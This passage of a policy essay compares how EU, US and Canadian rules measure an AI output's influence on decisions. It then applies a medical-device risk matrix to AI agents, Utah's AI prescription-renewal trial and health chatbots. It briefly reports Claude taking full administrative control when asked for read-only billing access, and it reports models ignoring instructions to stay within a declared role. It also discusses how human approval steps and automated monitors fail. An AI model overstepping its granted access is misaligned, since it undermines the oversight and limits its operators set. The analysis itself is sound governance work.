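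The guidelines handle splitting better than IMDRF's rule that each module keeps its own category. But a system's class still depends on what the developer intends, so a system that has more influence than intended could stay exempt until someone notices. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

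The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has an older and higher threshold. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

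Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The case is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred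 the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, because the lender makes the refusal. The lender would have those duties but could not explain the score, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This test comes closer than most to measuring actual influence because it depends on what lenders do with the score, but that also makes it hard for an agency to apply. Suppose 60 of an agency's 100 customers refuse everyone below a cutoff, while the other 40 barely look at the score. The same score is then an automated decision about some applicants and not about others. The agency could ask all its customers to promise that they do not draw strongly on the score, but that would only move the relabeling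 from the agency to the lenders. The Court also set no minimum for "strongly", and the case before it was easy because a low score nearly always led to refusal.

The Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 in a separate omnibus. The proposal would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. In July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

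### Colorado's two meanings of "substantial factor"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. An article on the legal news site Mondaq points out that, to meet this test, a system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it. The law never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start.

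The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, employment, homes, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to technology that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A company using such technology must give notice beforehand. After an adverse decision, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

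The law exempts tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review, so the official with the incomplete file would have no more protection in Colorado than in Europe. It also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and largely exempts hospitals covered by federal health privacy law. The chemotherapy-ranking software that the FDA exempts can therefore be largely exempt in Colorado too, where a hospital using it only has to give patients a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies.

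The state's attorney general can clarify what "materially influence" means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a factor too small to count:

- Under Standard 1, it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome.
- Under Standard 2, it is any factor that is not a "substantial factor". An output may be too small to count if independent information played a significantly larger role.

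Standard 2 reuses the phrase from 2024, but the phrase now narrows the law, which is nearly the opposite of its earlier effect. The standard is also a strained reading of the statute. Suppose a score provides a fifth of the case for refusing a tenant, and income and references provide the rest. A fifth isn't trivial, but Standard 2 could exempt the score because the other evidence mattered much more.

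Both standards presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it, and the decision is consistent with it. The presumption also applies when the output screens the information the decision-maker sees. Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The company can present evidence to rebut the presumption, and the two standards differ most in which evidence they accept.

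Standard 1 can be met by proof that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, which is about the best evidence a company can collect without running an experiment. Standard 2 requires that the decision-maker reviewed substantial other information, reached a result consistent with it, and had the authority and expertise to decide. A manager who sees a score, reads the file and then agrees with the score meets Standard 2 even if the score changed the manager's mind. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also had the images and the expertise to read them.

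The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it.

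### California and the federal agencies

California's threshold is much higher. The state's privacy rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

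This test is better than accepting any signature, because a reviewer who approves refusals without reading them fails the second part. But all three parts cover how the review happens, not whether the reviewer catches errors, so a trained reviewer who studies every file and still accepts most wrong outputs would pass.

California's rules also cover fewer companies and decisions than Colorado's. California exempts a business that falls below all three size thresholds in the state's privacy law, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado has no such exemption and includes nonprofits. California covers only decisions to provide or deny a service, while Colorado also covers prices and terms likely to limit someone's access to it.

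The US government applies a third test to its own agencies. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget defined AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer affected people a way to appeal. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", a score can qualify even if an official gives equal weight to an interview. A score that is one minor factor among many probably would not qualify, though it could still be enough under Colorado's Standard 1. Each agency decides whether its own systems qualify, so an agency that wants to avoid these requirements has a reason to describe a score as background.

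### Canada's graded duties

Canada's federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the scored questionnaire described earlier, for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. They do not have to decide whether a system's influence exceeds a threshold. One question is whether the automation is full or partial, so a human reviewer can lower the score, but the department still has to complete the assessment.

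The total places the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Outside experts must review systems at Level II and above, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

Graded duties reduce the incentive to lower a system's score slightly, because a system that drops one level usually keeps some of its duties. But a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score. This would move a system with a risk score of 55% from Level III to Level II. Good safeguards on paper could therefore remove the most direct safeguard, the requirement that a person make the final decision. IMDRF avoids this problem by advising developers to categorize software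 before they add risk controls.

### One tenant-screening score under six tests

Suppose a screening company uses credit and rental history to score applicants from 0 to 100 on their risk of not paying rent. One applicant scores 82. A trained manager at a large private landlord looks at the applicant's score, pay slips and references, and rejects her. The manager could have ignored the score. The table applies each test as if the case had happened in that test's jurisdiction.

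| Test | Does it cover the decision? | Does the score have enough influence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, as an assessment of creditworthiness | Irrelevant, because the score profiles her | Probably high-risk |
| GDPR and SCHUFA | Probably, because losing a home is a significant effect | Only if the landlord draws strongly on it | Depends on the landlord's practice |
| Colorado | Yes, as a residential lease | Presumed, because the refusal matches the score | Covered unless the landlord rebuts the presumption |
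| California | Yes, as housing | No, if the manager really analyzes the file | Probably not covered |
| US federal agencies | No, because the landlord is private | For an agency, only if it is a principal basis | Not covered |
| Canadian federal departments | No, because the landlord is private | For a department, any contribution counts | Not covered |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each rule covers, not from influence. The two government policies do not cover private landlords, though both could apply if an agency or department used the score to allocate public housing. The AI Act does not list private renting, so the result depends on what the score predicts. A score that predicts unpaid rent looks like a credit assessment, but one that predicts property damage does not, even though either could lead a landlord to refuse the applicant the same apartment.

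The remaining differences between the tests concern the manager's role. Her involvement probably takes the landlord outside California's rules, while in Colorado it gives the landlord a way to rebut the presumption. Under SCHUFA, the result depends on how she uses the score. Under the AI Act, her involvement does not affect the system's classification. If the landlord dismissed her and rejected everyone who scored above 80, California's rules would apply and the case under Article 22 would be much stronger, but the classification under the AI Act would stay the same.

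The landlord could also accept the applicant but charge her more. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) give the example of a tenant charged a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. The draft rules treat the higher deposit as an adverse outcome, and the landlord's explanation must include the score. In California, the higher deposit would probably fall outside the rules even if no person was involved in the decision, because the landlord did not deny her the home.

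None of these tests requires anyone to measure the score's actual influence before deciding whether the rules apply. Suppose the manager refuses 100 applicants in a year, and a trial that hid the scores showed that she would have refused 40 of them anyway, so the score caused the other 60 refusals. A regulator needs that number most, but the landlord could honestly claim the California exemption without knowing it.

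### Where to set the threshold

Business groups argue that Colorado's threshold is too low. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) contrasts it with California's and warns of disruption to routine business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a decision-maker reviews and happens to agree with. Even after the department chose Standard 2, Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

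The objection is right that agreement with a score doesn't prove the score influenced the decision. Suppose a score and a careful manager agree on 900 of 1,000 rental applicants, but the score changed her decision on only 30. The presumption of influence applies to all 900, and the landlord can rebut it only by keeping evidence of how the manager reached each decision. A low threshold also covers trivial tools. Colorado's legislature had to exempt calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters by name, and nobody can list every harmless tool in advance.

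The case for the presumption is that only the landlord has evidence of whether a score changed the manager's mind, so a rejected applicant cannot prove that it did. Landlords can collect this evidence by having managers record a provisional decision before they open the score. Colorado's duties are also fairly light, so wrongly covering a harmless tool costs much less than it would under a law that required an annual audit. Companies would still have to pay for notices, records and staff time, and Crenshaw complains that the state has not published an estimate of the cost.

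AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, asked Colorado for a different exception, which would let companies rebut the presumption by showing that they consistently apply fixed rules, such as cutoffs for bankruptcy, missed payments or credit scores. The interim draft accepts consistently applied hard cutoffs as evidence. This makes sense for bankruptcy, a fact the lender can check without the software, but much less sense for a credit score. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, the score determines every refusal, and applying the cutoff more consistently increases the score's influence.

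When a lender's software merely compares a score with a cutoff, as a clerk once did, the influence lies in the score, which another company calculated. The lender could still cite its own software's limited role as a rebuttal. The SCHUFA judgment closed this gap in Europe. Colorado should accept a cutoff as a rebuttal only when the cutoff applies to something other than an automated score.

High thresholds have the opposite problem, because a company can stay below them by hiring a reviewer. If a landlord refuses 2,000 applicants a year and a manager spends two minutes on each, the review takes about 67 hours. At $30 an hour, the landlord would pay about $2,000 a year to avoid California's duties, which include giving notice and offering either an opt-out or a human appeal. Two minutes may be too short to count as analysis, but a regulator would have to examine the landlord's records to find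 out. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness.

Supporters of a high threshold can fairly answer that human review is worth encouraging. Crenshaw argues that Colorado's presumption removes the incentive to provide it, because the law still applies to a company when its reviewer agrees with the tool. But human review is only worth encouraging if the reviewer corrects errors. A landlord who wants credit for it should have to show that managers reject wrong scores planted as a test, and a developer of medical software should have to pass the same kind of test.

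A legislature can set different thresholds for different duties. Giving notice, explaining decisions and correcting wrong data are cheap enough to require whenever an output has more than a trivial influence on a decision. Outside audits and testing before release are expensive, so they should apply to high-stakes systems unless the company can show that the output seldom changes a decision. The company should bear the burden of proof because enforcement budgets are small. Colorado's legislature, for example, gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the state's AI law in the fiscal year the law takes effect, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

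## Whether the matrix fits AI agents

Laws on automated decisions apply a test of how much an output contributes to a decision that someone else makes. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or ordering a drug. Because its outputs are actions rather than advice, there may be no one else making the decision.

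In the medical matrix, treating counts as the highest level of influence. IMDRF included treatment through medicines in that level, so an agent that orders a drug or changes a dose belongs in the top row. The category of such an agent, from II to IV, therefore depends only on the stakes.

IMDRF had little reason to plan for this, because N12 excludes software that drives a hardware device. The working group designed its three levels of influence mainly for programs that inform people, and it didn't need to distinguish between kinds of action.

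Tiering agents by stakes alone would be workable, but it would not reward developers for limiting what an agent may do. Developers could also easily avoid the top row by adding an approval button. If a doctor has to press the button before an order goes out, the agent arguably only drives care, and it drops one category. Whether that drop is justified depends on how people use approval buttons.

### How much autonomy people give agents

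Some of the most detailed figures come from one developer, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, using sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

Claude Code's default at the time was to ask the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often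 because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agents also worked alone for longer. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But agents take many actions, and if irreversible ones were spread evenly and independently, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). Complexity isn't the same as stakes, but approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, whatever the stakes.

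These figures come from one company's customers, and software engineering made up nearly half of the actions. Claude produced the ratings, and Anthropic could not see any review outside its own systems.

The study does show that agents differ in ways the top row of the matrix doesn't capture. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records on request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. N12 would count retrieving a record as informing, its lowest level, despite the higher risk score. The matrix measures harm to the patient's health, but not the harm of showing a record to the wrong person.

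### Approval without review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate in a hospital, that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it planted one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

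An approval step that stops 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces expected harm by 13.6%. The matrix would treat the reduction as much larger. If each step of influence makes harm ten times greater, a reviewer would have to stop 90% of dangerous actions to justify moving an agent down one level, far more than the testers stopped. An automated check that Anthropic ran on the same commands blocked 89%.

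The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Since August 2026, the automated check has replaced the prompts by default for most individual and team subscribers. But the result fits the experiments on doctors, and real users avoid the prompts in many ways. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that its agent asks before acting, even though many customers have turned the prompts off.

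People seem to pay more attention to a plan. When Claude presents one for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often prefer another approach rather than see a danger, but they have at least read the plan. An agent that asks for approval once for its plan, and again before the few irreversible steps, would probably get better review than one that asks 200 times.

### Harmless steps and unplanned actions

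Even a careful reviewer can approve every step of a harmful task. Suppose a clinic's agent can open patient records and post notices on the clinic's public website. Both actions are routine, but the agent can combine them to publish someone's diagnosis. IMDRF's rule that each module keeps its own category can likewise miss harm that comes from modules working together.

Medicine also has a slower version of the problem. Renewing a blood pressure drug for 90 days is a small act, but after eight renewals in a row, a patient may have gone two years without anyone checking their kidneys or asking about side effects. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to AI renewals partly on these grounds, warning that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years". A cap on consecutive renewals would help, but someone has to foresee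 that particular sequence to set one. Measurements can miss such sequences too. Anthropic could analyze its customers' agents only one action at a time, so its 0.8% figure excludes harm from combinations of reversible steps.

Agents also choose many of their actions at run time, after the developer has written the statement of intended purpose. A developer knows that its stroke software will examine a scan and name a type of stroke, but may not know whether an agent that "helps patients manage their prescriptions" will message a pharmacy, contact a relative or ask for a cheaper drug. The stakes of an action can also depend on facts that nobody has until the agent acts. In Anthropic's example, a command that sends code to a repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public.

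An agent's declared use does not fully limit what it does, because agents sometimes exceed their assigned task. For example, when Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing at Anthropic, it chose a role with full administrative control.

### Rating each action

The best answer to these problems is to rate an agent's actions instead of the agent. A regulator or hospital could keep both ideas behind the matrix and turn them into permission rules, with stakes on one axis and reversibility on the other:

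| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Agent acts alone and keeps a log | Agent acts alone within a fixed limit, and someone checks a sample |
| High stakes | Automated check, then a delay in which a person can cancel | Approval by a person who has shown that they catch errors, or no permission at all |

For AI agents, reversibility replaces influence because every action takes effect unless something stops it. Actions still differ in whether anyone can repair a mistake in time. A clinic can cancel a refill before the patient collects it, but it can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed.

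This approach has a large advantage over the original matrix because permissions can enforce the declared level of influence. A label warning against reliance on a program works only if doctors follow it, whereas an agent without the credentials to change a dose cannot change one, even if it decides that it should, unless it finds a way around the restriction. The software can also apply the rules at the moment of action, when it has the details of the patient, drug and destination. It can log each action too, so a regulator can later find out what the agent did without relying on anyone's memory.

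Developers already build systems like this. Anthropic's automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outsider. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. But the check is also an AI system, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

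Rating actions one at a time doesn't prevent harmful combinations unless the rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, the clinic could bar its agent from posting publicly once it has opened a patient's record. That would prevent the leak but block some harmless notices. Somebody also has to decide which sequences to guard against, and the list will never be complete.

### A refill in four steps

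Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage repeat prescriptions for a blood pressure drug. The agent reads the patient's record, drafts a refill, submits it to the pharmacy and, if the readings are high, changes the dose. The table starts by rating the situation serious, as IMDRF did in its blood pressure example. The last column assumes that no person checks any of these steps.

| Step | Role under N12 | Category by itself | Suggested category within the task |
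|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record and lists drugs and test results | Informs | I | III, or IV if the agent may change the dose |
| Drafts a refill at the same dose | Drives | II | III |
| Submits the refill | Treats | III | III |
| Changes the dose and submits it | Treats | III | IV |

The first two steps, reading and drafting, move to higher categories because their mistakes reach the patient. If the agent overlooks a blood test showing that the drug has become unsafe, it will draft and submit the refill anyway. A step should therefore take the category of the most serious later action that relies on it, unless a person between the two catches most of the errors. If a doctor signs every draft and has caught most of the mistakes planted as a test, reading and drafting can return to Categories I and II.

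N12 puts the plain refill and the dose change in the same category because both treat the same condition. The dose change is more dangerous because it is a new decision, whereas the refill repeats a doctor's decision about a drug the patient already takes. A misplaced decimal point in the new dose could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. If the regulator rates the stakes by what a mistake could do, as it should have done for insulin, changing the dose becomes critical and moves to Category IV.

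The whole task then falls in Category IV, because a product takes the highest category among its uses. If the clinic withholds permission to change doses, the task drops to Category III. This is a genuine redesign, which an inspector could verify by checking the agent's credentials.

The matrix becomes less helpful if patients use the agent at home. Under N12's note on lay users, the plain refill also reaches Category IV if patients have no professional support. The refill and the dose change are then in the same category again, this time because no category is higher than IV.

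### What the proposed replacements add

Several frameworks are meant to distinguish the agents that the top row groups together. The four degrees of autonomy in N81, the 2025 supplement from IMDRF, describe the refill agent better than "treats" does. Under N81, the agent is non-autonomous if a doctor approves every refill and conditionally autonomous if it passes only difficult cases to a doctor, but the degrees impose no duties.

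*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and stop it. This makes autonomy a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could offer a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. The approver level is the weak point, because someone who approves 97% of prompts without reading them is formally an approver but has not much more influence than an observer. The level can also differ between customers, or change for the same customer after a few hundred sessions.

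In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and its generality. A refill agent might have high autonomy and very low generality, while a general office assistant could have the reverse. Separating efficacy from autonomy is useful because an agent that acts alone in a test environment can do little harm. However, the profile doesn't assign an agent to a tier, so two regulators could agree on all four ratings and still demand different safeguards. A regulator would also have to add stakes, which are not one of the four dimensions.

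The voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, comes closest to setting rules for each action. It advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and check that this human oversight remains effective. The last recommendation is the most valuable addition, because the other frameworks describe the reviewer's role but don't call for checks on how well the reviewer performs it. A regulator could combine this recommendation with N12's ratings of stakes, adjusted for the harm the action itself could do.

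### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Something close to the refill example has been running in Utah since January 2026. A company called Doctronic offers residents an AI system that renews prescriptions, at $4 each according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the service for 12 months.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Although the agreement is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the system checks a national prescription database. If the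 database has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician. The AI then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills.

These limits deal with two of the problems above, since they rule out dose changes and restrict long chains of renewals. Human review then shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
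2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Later descriptions differ. Nonalgorithmic applies the first two numbers to each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing every order in July, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

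Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that means both doctors doubted about 22 of the AI's 720 recommendations to renew. The doctors also thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 requests it declined to renew.

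The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as a success if either of two doctors accepts it. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors would not have seen the answer.

From January to September, there were 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to an investigation published by the broadcaster KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. The state has started its own review, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

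About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements to the later phases. Easier renewals could help patients, since many people stop taking drugs they need when renewing them is difficult, and much of rural Utah is short of doctors.

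The harshest critic was the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which asked for the program's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including of the dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded by inviting the board to review the trial's data, including how often the AI and the doctors agreed. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe for independent use.

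The board's standard may be stricter than ordinary practice. Doctronic's proposal to the state says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, and if so, the AI's questions could be an improvement. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew. But a doctor who knows a test is missing can order one. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues, quoted by Nonalgorithmic from *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no public evidence that the system can see the results, and wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

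Utah's phases also run the opposite way from the matrix. Oversight is heaviest while a doctor approves every renewal and the AI has the least influence, and lightest once the AI acts alone. This makes sense if the first two phases produce good evidence that the AI is safe, but they cover a small number of renewals for that. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000. The first 250 patients also average fewer than two per drug, though the evidence would be better if the phases apply to each group of medicines separately.

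The last phase is unlikely to catch rare errors quickly. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 19% chance. By the time a reviewer finds the mistake, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

The AI's influence can also grow without any change in its declared purpose. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors considered many of its refusals too cautious. That might help patients, but it would also remove doctors from cases they now see. The system's category under N12 would stay the same because its definition statement would not change. A regulator should restart the first phase after such a change, at least for the affected drugs.

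No federal regulator seems likely to require this. The American exemption for decision support covers recommendations to health professionals, so it does not obviously fit a service that deals directly with patients. Even so, the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News reports that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the program in Utah.

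The simplest improvement would be to sort the drugs by stakes. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says that most of the drugs in the trial are low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many more. Utah has already cleared a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. Doctronic's list includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding. The signed agreement applies the same three phases to all of them. Utah could let the AI renew the vitamins without a doctor's approval almost at once, and keep requiring that approval for the blood thinners until the AI has access to test results and a much longer track record.

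## Whether the matrix fits general-purpose models

The matrix starts from a statement of what the software is for, which a regulator can read broadly or narrowly. A general-purpose model has no single stated use. One person may ask it to explain a blood test, draft a lease and debug a program. Utah could sort Doctronic's drugs by stakes because the agreement lists them all, but nobody can list every task for a general-purpose model.

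On the broad reading, everything the model can do counts as a use. N12 gives a product the highest category that any of its uses falls into, and anyone can ask a capable model to interpret a brain scan, so every capable model would be in Category IV. The category would no longer help a regulator decide where to look first. The duties would also be unaffordable. If a developer had to run a $1 million study for each of 500 medical uses, it would spend $500 million before release, and it might have to repeat the studies after a large update.

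On the narrow reading, only declared uses count. IMDRF took this view in N12, where the highest-category rule covers only the situations in the developer's definition statement. A developer that declares no medical purpose has no medical device to rank, even if millions of people ask its model about chest pain. The FDA can look past such a statement, as it did with WHOOP, but the matrix has no step for doing so.

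### Health chatbots and their disclaimers

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a health section of ChatGPT that can read a user's medical records and fitness data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the section is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports clinicians without replacing them. The company suggested using it to understand test results and prepare for appointments, and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. That number had passed 300 million by the wide launch in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

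The declared use sounds like informing care. But OpenAI also said that feedback from more than 260 physicians had shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. That work is sensible, and it is also triage, which counts as driving care under N12. The next table shows ratings for four questions that a user who is short of breath might ask within five minutes, assuming a regulator treated the chatbot as a device.

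| What the user asks | What the answer does | Category in a critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| What a blood clot in the lung is | Informs | II |
| How today's blood test compares with the last one | Informs | II |
| Whether to go to the hospital tonight | Drives, because it is triage | III |
| Whether the symptoms mean a clot | Diagnoses | IV |

The third question is at the center of a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed on 22 July, the day before the wide launch. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that hours before a medical emergency, he asked an older model, GPT-4o, about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to the hospital. The model allegedly replied that it was "not something dangerous". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that Winters had put off treatment for about six weeks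 and nearly died of a clot in the lung. He wants the court to halt the health feature until independent auditors verify its safety. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he argues ChatGPT crossed from giving information into practicing medicine, while OpenAI says it does not intend the chatbot to replace professionals.

These are allegations, and one case doesn't show how often such answers occur. But nobody else checks a chatbot's reassurance, just as nobody else checks the scans that a triage program files as normal. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million weekly health users, and one in 10,000 has an emergency and asks whether to seek care. If the model wrongly reassures 2% of those 30,000 people, and half of the people it reassures stay home, 300 people a week would delay urgent treatment. The same chatbot might send many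 more people to the hospital who would otherwise have waited, so a regulator would need both numbers.

A developer could try to keep a model within its declared role by instructing it. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested this on two popular models. Both readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to follow the FDA's guidelines. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. The FDA has also since become more lenient about single recommendations, though only when the reader is a health professional. Still, an instruction is a much weaker limit than a missing permission, because a model that can write text is still able to write a diagnosis.

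### What the FDA has asked about generative AI

The FDA has so far concentrated on products that declare a medical purpose. According to the FDA, its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024 and discussed generative AI for mental health a year later. At the second meeting, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the committee would not focus on broadly available tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Public speakers still raised them, and two researchers presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm.

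The FDA asked the committee about four versions of an AI therapy for depression, and the members considered each one riskier than the one before:

1. A doctor prescribes it to an adult with a diagnosis.
2. Adults who already have a diagnosis can get it without a prescription.
3. It diagnoses and treats depression by itself in people with no diagnosis.
4. It does the same for several conditions related to sadness.

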